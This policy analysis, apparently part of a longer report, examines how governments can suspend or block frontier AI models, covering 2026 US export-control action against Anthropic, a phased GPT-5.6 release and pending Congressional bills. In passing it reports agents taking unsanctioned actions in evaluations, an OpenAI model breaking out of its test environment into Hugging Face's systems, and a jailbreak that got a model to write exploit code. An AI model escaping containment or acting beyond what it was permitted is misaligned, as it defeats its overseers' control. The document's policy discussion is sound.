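However, the tests are largely about content, and political content comes first on the list of risks. They were not designed to determine whether a model could evade its developer's control. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover most internal use. China's system shows that a government can make developers wait for permission, but it is weaker evidence that officials can judge catastrophic risk.

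Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has tested leading models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. It tests by agreement with the developers and has no statutory power to demand a model. A developer that dislikes its findings can release the model anyway.

The institute can still produce persuasive evidence. In July 2026 it reported nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action during its tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). But its access depends on the developer's agreement, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

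### How rare such powers are

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no jurisdiction that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its findings. In this respect, most governments' arrangements are closer to the British institute than to the AI Office.

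A second survey, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, so seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for mitigating risks and controlling how AI is deployed. Preparedness is a generous standard, because a country can have a power on paper and never use it.

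Regulators used other laws for the best-known suspensions of AI services. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy, added privacy information, an opt-out and age checks, and reopened it about four weeks later. The regulator acted quickly and secured changes, but its order concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

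### What a foreign order can do

People outside Italy kept using ChatGPT while the Italian order was in force. An EU withdrawal would likewise remove a model only from the EU market. It would still be on sale in the United States, where someone could use it to attack a European hospital.

An order has even less effect when the developer has published its model's weights. In January 2025 the same Italian authority acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

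A foreign regulator can have an effect beyond its own market if a developer changes its product everywhere to comply. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will happen with AI. Some think it mostly won't, because a developer can sell the same model worldwide and attach fuller paperwork in Europe. Others think it will, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and building a separate version for each market would cost too much.

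Whether a European order would also protect people elsewhere probably depends on the safeguard. Retraining a model to refuse dangerous requests changes every copy, and better protection for its weights helps people in every country. A filter that runs on the developer's servers, however, is easy to switch on for European customers alone. In the 90% case, if a filter was enough to restore the old level, the developer could limit it to Europe. An attacker might then avoid the filter by connecting through a server in another country.

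The EU's power over an American developer ultimately depends on the value of the European market. A company can escape an EU order by leaving Europe and losing its customers there, or it can stay and risk a fine based on its worldwide turnover. An order from its own government is harder to avoid, because its staff and many of its computers are under that government's jurisdiction.

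## How did the US government intervene in 2026 without a licensing law?

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours. Congress had passed no law requiring a licence for a frontier model, and ten days before the letter President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any such requirement. Over the summer, officials influenced further releases through requests, meetings and an unpublished framework.

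### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement began the process that led to the executive order of 2 June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use the testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The framework would let a developer ask whether its model was covered, give officials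 access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

The 30 days come before the release to these partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published on 8 June, pointed out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners can have a model to themselves. The order also has no rule for what happens if officials dislike what they find. The classified tests measure whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so on paper the scheme is well short of an adequacy review.

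Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban, because a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court.

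The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to both promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thought the order had the basic structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria covered too few models, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

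### Fable and Mythos go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic try to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

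The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone late that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Fortune).

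Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad. The Commerce Department can also write privately to a single company to inform it that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is-informed" letter relied on two provisions:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
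- A regulation covers exports with an unacceptable risk of ending up with military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the powers novel. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and for years it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". Anthropic complied anyway. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later.

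### The evidence against Fable

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence of one. The source was a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

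Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. If these results are right, the order removed a product used worldwide because of an ability that anyone could get elsewhere, which would make it a clear example of a wrongful block.

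Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence to compare it with. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but not for restricting every foreigner. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He said assessment was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

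The restriction ended in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that his officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

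Nobody published a test that Fable failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see how they justified a worldwide shutdown.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that secrecy also made it unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Department of War. The article recommended that the Commerce Department state publicly what threat it was addressing, what would resolve it and whether other models might face the same treatment.

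Anthropic objected to the process. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and said this order met none of those conditions. It added that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, every developer would have to stop releasing models, because no known safeguard resists all jailbreaks.

### GPT-5.6 and the permission nobody gave

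OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month. OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get the model at first. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that there were about 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one.

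In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the process as the quickest route to a wide release while the government was still developing its framework.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 to be below its Critical threshold for cyber capability, but cited remaining uncertainty as a reason to release the model in phases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan because of the government's request. Officials therefore altered a risk decision without issuing an order.

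CAISI then ran more tests, while OpenAI's technical staff were in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited launch. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026).

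A White House official rejected this description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This may well be right as a matter of law, since no statute or published rule required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI did wait, and said it had received a green light from the government's leadership.

### Trusted partners and an unpublished framework

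Reports in July suggested that this control was extending beyond individual releases to the choice of early users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that officials were dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had previously chosen these partners themselves. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. According to Quartz (2026), a new programme called Gold Eagle would handle the approvals centrally. The White House again said participation was voluntary. These reports rest on unnamed sources, but they are consistent with the partner approvals for Mythos and GPT-5.6.

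On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported. Three people told Axios that only participants would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

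Some of this secrecy is justified, because published cyber tests could help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But The Next Web reported that only the tests and the threshold were classified, and the White House withheld the unclassified framework as well. A developer outside the group couldn't tell whether its next model was covered or how to become a trusted partner.

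In September the legal group Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to the document, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' agreement to test their models.

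### The Joint Commitment

Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on 29 September. Deadlines for auditors, controls and board reviews followed on 3 December, with no penalty for missing them.

These promises could make it easier to see whether a developer follows its own procedures. An auditor may find problems that officials would miss in a 30-day test, and directors who have reviewed a risk cannot later claim they were not told about it. But the promises give auditors and directors no public authority, so they cannot stop a release on the public's behalf.

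A signatory could make the promises enforceable under California's SB 53 by writing them into its safety framework, but it does not have to.

### Standards, reasons and appeals

| Step | Did officials name a standard? | Did they give reasons? | Could a developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Classified, and limited to cyber capability | They may share their assessments "as appropriate" | The order creates no rights enforceable in court |
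| Controls on Fable and Mythos | A legal one about foreign military intelligence, but no technical threshold | No details in the letter, and verbal evidence of a jailbreak | Anthropic negotiated, and a customer sued |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | None in public | None in detail | There was no formal decision to appeal |
| Approval of partners | None in public | None in public | No known route |
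| August framework | Known only to participants | Unknown | Unknown |
| Joint Commitment | Deadlines for auditors, controls and board reviews | Does not apply, as officials make no decision about a model | Nothing to appeal, as there is no penalty |

The export controls were the only step with clear legal force, and they at least identified a statute. A company can challenge an order like that, but a request is much harder to challenge because officials can reply that the company was free to refuse.

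### How a voluntary scheme binds

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June order. With that answer, he publicly connected the voluntary review with the compulsory controls.

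The effect on a developer is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a 30-day review costs a company $200 million in delayed sales, while a sudden shutdown would cost it $1 billion. The company saves money by accepting the review if it thinks that refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 20 percentage points:

$200 million / $1 billion = 20%

Companies would be less likely to accept a longer review. At the same daily cost, a 90-day review would cost $600 million, and the company would accept it only if refusing raised the chance of a shutdown by more than 60 percentage points. According to Just Security's June article, officials originally planned a 90-day review, and cutting it to 30 days was critical to winning the industry's support. When a review is short and companies fear the consequences of refusing it, they can therefore behave nearly as they would under a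 legal duty.

Officials also reward developers that cooperate by letting them help choose the trusted partners and design the framework. The same article argued that large companies might welcome this, because it would let them use the state's authority and keep smaller rivals out. It also predicted that the courts would block any compulsory scheme without a basis in statute. Four days later, the Commerce Department cited a statute for a compulsory order against one company. The voluntary scheme was formally unchanged, but ignoring it became much riskier.

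HSF Kramer suggested to its clients that cooperation might get faster and better results than a lawsuit. If most companies take that advice, courts may not test the government's legal theory, while companies behave as if it were sound.

OpenAI would probably have cooperated to some extent without the threat. It had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the Fable letter, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). However, it had not expected the government to approve each customer. What had happened to Anthropic must have made that condition harder to refuse, though there is no public evidence of how much harder.

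The Center for American Progress concluded that these steps together amount to "de facto licensing", although no single one does. Adam Conner wrote both that analysis and the Lawfare article, so they count as one assessment. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. He objects to a power without public rules because an administration could use it to favour its friends. He wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps to reserve a right to override the president.

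"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 release well but the wider system less well, because a licensing law would also require every covered developer to apply and officials to decide on each application. Under the 2026 arrangements, a company can choose not to approach the government, though officials may still write to it, and officials can ignore a dangerous model without explaining why.

Under the June order, the partnership is voluntary and every decision stays with the companies. The administration describes the whole system this way, which leaves out the 18 days when Anthropic legally needed a licence to offer its own models to foreigners.

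### The 90% case in Washington

The first uncertainty for the developer in the 90% case is whether the review applies to its model. If the model's main danger is help with biological weapons, the June order may not cover it, because the classified tests measure only cyber capability.

Suppose the model poses a cyber danger and is above the secret threshold. If the developer takes part, officials can test the model for up to 30 days and will probably find that its safeguards fail in about one test in ten. They have no public figure to compare this with, but they might still ask for a limited release to vetted partners, as they did with GPT-5.6. That would be sensible, because a one-in-ten failure rate matters much less among 20 vetted organisations than among millions of strangers, and the developer could use the time to get the safeguards' success rate back to 99%.

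The developer would point out that a rival already sells a similar model. Anthropic made a similar argument in June and supported it with test results, but the controls stayed in place for another two and a half weeks. The models that could reproduce Fable's results stayed on sale throughout. Officials do not have to treat similar products alike, so they might restrict the developer's model and not its rival's.

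If the developer skips the review and releases the model anyway, it could receive a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the model could be offline the same evening. That is far faster than the European Commission can act, and it would cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine. Officials would not have to show that the release was clearly unreasonable, or even that 90% was too low. They could also choose not to act against a release that no careful developer would defend, and nobody outside the government could make them.

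Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that giving a foreigner a model's weights is probably an export of technology, so the department would have a firmer legal basis for controlling the publication of weights than it had for controlling access to Fable. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the department would have to write to the developer before the weights were published. It might know about the plan only if the developer had volunteered for the review.

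## What would the bills before Congress let a regulator do?

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, but several members had written bills that would give officials the power to stop a model. The bills differ most in when that power begins. Some would let a regulator reject a release because the safeguards are too weak, while others would leave the decision with the developer until a catastrophe was close.

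The three leading proposals are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the company's sealed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reported the intrusion first, and OpenAI explained its part five days later. OpenAI had not released the model, so a law that covered only releases would not have applied.

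The break-in prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Without that ability, a developer couldn't obey an emergency order to stop a model. A strict version of the duty would make it hard to publish a model's weights, since the developer couldn't shut down copies on other people's computers.

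Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day. They had begun work on it before the break-in, as part of a much longer June draft called the Great American AI Act. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

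The July text would have required OpenAI to report the event to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, because it counts losing control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. California's SB 53 did not cover the event.

### An emergency order, step by step

Section 8 of the July text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as release, and it applies to every company that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. An order would go through these stages:

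1. **Preliminary determination.** The Secretary decides, on a first look at the evidence, that the risk exists. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, or a technical assessment.
2. **Warning.** The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.
3. **Provisional order.** The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. It has to state what the danger is, what the developer must stop doing and what would end the restriction.
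4. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
5. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts for 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a fresh finding each time.
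6. **Court.** The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A developer that waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing might not get a decision until day 40. No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Commerce Department's controls on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days in June. Under Section 8, Anthropic would have had a right to see the evidence, but a similar suspension could have ended before a judge reviewed it.

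The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". At Davis-Besse, officials held back partly because they thought they needed direct proof of a leak. An undefined standard could cause the same hesitation here, or let a less cautious Secretary act on very little evidence. The Secretary may publish methods for assessing these risks but doesn't have to. A Secretary who does would have to apply them before making a final finding.

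The Secretary could restrict a model only for certain users, or only while specified safeguards are missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers fine-tuned versions and any later model trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making small changes to the model and renaming it.

Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might earn more than the penalty by keeping its main model on sale. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and, for anyone who wilfully breaks the order, up to ten years in prison.

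Section 8 would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds. The June letter to Anthropic cited foreign military intelligence, so the Commerce Department could probably send a similar letter, although the developer could argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

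### What happens before an emergency

The July text would also require an adequacy review of "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The verifier would report at least every six months.

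Suppose the developer in the 90% case is this large, and its verifier concludes that the safeguards are too weak and recommends restoring the 99% level. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the result within 30 days of the original report.

The process may then stop, because the bill sets penalties for refusing the verifier access or failing to file the required reports but lists none for ignoring a recommendation. The developer could reply that it disagrees, publish a redacted copy of the criticism and keep selling the model. The verifier is required to refer the matter to the Secretary only if the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

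The verifier might not object to the 90% level, because the bill weighs benefits against risks, which could let a popular model pass.

One possible way around this gap is the minimum requirements for safety frameworks that the Under Secretary would have to write, which might be used to set a minimum strength for safeguards. Another is the rules on verifiers, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". But Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer would surely quote that description if the Under Secretary tried to use the duty to write a framework to make it reach 99%.

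Early warning would be weaker for other developers. They would send incident reports to the Under Secretary, who must review them but has no duty to pass them on. The Secretary "may" issue an order but is never required to. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank also had many findings before the bank failed, and the bill sets no deadline for acting on a serious one.

The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but may not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could change it to cover them.

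### From overriding the states to setting a floor

Preemption, where a federal law displaces state laws, was the most disputed part of the original package. The June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written".

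The July version was narrower but had no end date. It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this version was aimed at.

In exchange, developers would have faced some tougher penalties. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a missing document. The July text would have counted each day of delay as a separate violation, so a developer that was 30 days late could have owed $30 million. A court could also have ordered the developer to comply.

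The July text is less clear about a state law that forbids dangerous releases. New York's original ban on models posing an unreasonable risk was neither a disclosure rule nor an audit rule, so a state could argue that the text doesn't preempt a similar ban. A state licensing scheme is more likely to be preempted, because the clause on audits covers requirements to get "certification" or "other approval" before a release. General laws that don't target AI developers, such as negligence law, would still apply.

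In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate to let states go beyond any federal minimum. In its letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition also asked for binding standards set by the government, saying that transparency alone would "continue to fall short".

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", do the same. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

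For the 90% case, the revision's more important change is that California or New York could pass a stricter law and the federal act would not displace it. The federal part still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding safety standards, so a regulator would struggle to object to the 90% level unless it considered the model dangerous enough to block.

### MONITOR: approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Verification organisations would do the evaluations.

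In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued in September that every company should be required to accept independent monitors, and compared the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves with Congress's failure on social media. The licensing system goes further than monitoring because a monitor's bad report can lead to the refusal of a license.

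Requiring approval changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Officials with an emergency power have to act to stop a model, so doubt and delay favour the developer. Under licensing, the model stays off the market while officials decide. The Davis-Besse reactor kept running during the argument about cracks, but a new AI model that needed a licence would have to wait for a similar dispute to be settled.

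The regulator could therefore act on the 90% release without claiming that anyone was in imminent danger. It could ask why the developer had lowered its requirement and refuse approval until the safeguards improved. If the rival's similar model was released after the law took effect, the regulator would also know more about it, because it would have gone through the same process. If the regulator had approved that model at 90%, the developer could fairly ask for the same treatment. If the rival had needed 99% to get approval, the developer would lose its main excuse for lowering its requirement.

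Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But a licence would be an official decision, unlike the go-ahead for GPT-5.6, so the government could no longer deny having given permission.

Approval before release still comes too late for a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face while it was being tested. To control testing and internal use, a licensing law has to cover them separately.

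### SAFE AI: standards, evaluators and a speed limit

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three leading bills with sponsors from both parties. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three.

The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the developer used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes an emergency power for a "serious and immediate danger", according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors promise civil penalties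 and due process.

Binding standards would make the 90% case much simpler. If the government required safeguards that held in 95% of tests, the model would fail, whatever the developer's framework said before or after it was amended. If the government required 85%, the model would meet the standard, and the Secretary would need some other reason to call it unacceptably dangerous. In both cases, the developer could no longer lower the requirement on the grounds that a rival had released a similar model.

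A single percentage would be a crude standard because a safeguard can do well on easy tests and badly on the few that matter. Evaluators working inside the company could examine which attacks succeeded and how much help the model then gave. They could also do this before launch, when it is easiest to arrange another month of work.

The bill's most unusual power concerns the speed of development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on inputs to their development such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let a regulator intervene before a model is built.

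No other leading bill addresses that decision so directly, but the power would be hard to use. Capability has no agreed unit, so officials might find it easier to limit computing power, which they can measure. A company that found a more efficient training method could then stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This provision fits the Hugging Face break-in, where the model did the damage, better than the 90% case, where a person gets past the safeguards and the model does what that person wants.

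The main weakness of the draft SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin for 18 months. Until then, the act would work much like Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, and a developer could release the 90% model unless officials saw an immediate danger.

Some of the delay is understandable, since the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. The July version of FRONTIER had a similar problem. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for verifiers, and very large developers then had up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department issued that licence on the day it finished the rules, the first adequacy review might not begin for about 18 months.

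### The Senate's duty of care

In September, Senate negotiators were working on another approach, a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a government power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

A duty of care normally requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harming others, a standard similar to the one in California's SB 1047. Under such a duty, the 90% release could be unlawful well before any danger was imminent.

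The duty of reasonable care would mainly give developers a reason to be careful before a release, because lawyers can argue for years afterwards about whether a developer met it. Only the blocking power could keep a particular model off the market, and its reach would depend on how Congress defined "unsafe".

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Kennedy's proposal would join a safety bill from Josh Hawley and a ban on superintelligence proposed by Bernie Sanders, and that none of the three had a timetable for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to vote on their bill.

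### Two proposals from Anthropic

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model, but the draft bill it circulated in October would leave the decision to a judge. A block would require a catastrophic and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

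Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically check developers and their models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

These limits would have protected Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department would have had to bring its evidence about Fable to a judge, and its demonstration would probably have failed because several other models could match it. But the limits would also protect the developer in the 90% case. The government might show that the release was careless, unnecessary and impossible to defend, and still lose because it couldn't show that a catastrophe was imminent.

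Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. The criticism has some merit, because the draft would limit the government's power to block models and preempt some state laws. The July version of FRONTIER was partly open to the same criticism because it also ruled out the use of other federal powers in an emergency, though it let the Secretary act before a judge reviewed the decision. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and called its proposals "sensible policies".

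In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei asked for more: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

These powers would let officials intervene much earlier than a judge applying the October draft could. Outside testers would probably find the weak safeguards in the 90% case before the release. But the outline's blocking power applies to training, so a law based on it would still need to say whether officials could stop an already trained model whose main fault was a weak filter.

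### The proposals side by side

| | FRONTIER, July text | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What lets officials stop a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer has no approval | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Imminent risk of a listed kind |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal regulator | Secretary of Commerce | A judge |
| Who has to make the case | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | The developer, to get approval | The developer, to meet the standards | The government |
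| Models used internally | Covered | Approval applies to release | Tested before internal use | Covers use as well as release |
| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Kept | Kept | Some overridden |
| The 90% release | Blocked only in an emergency | Regulator could refuse it | Blocked if unacceptably dangerous; standards apply later | Blocked only in an emergency |

MONITOR and SAFE AI offer the clearest ways to stop a clearly unreasonable release before the danger is imminent, even without using the words "clearly unreasonable". But a licensing official or a binding standard can also stop a release that a careful developer could have defended, so these bills would prevent more bad decisions but also wrongly block more releases.

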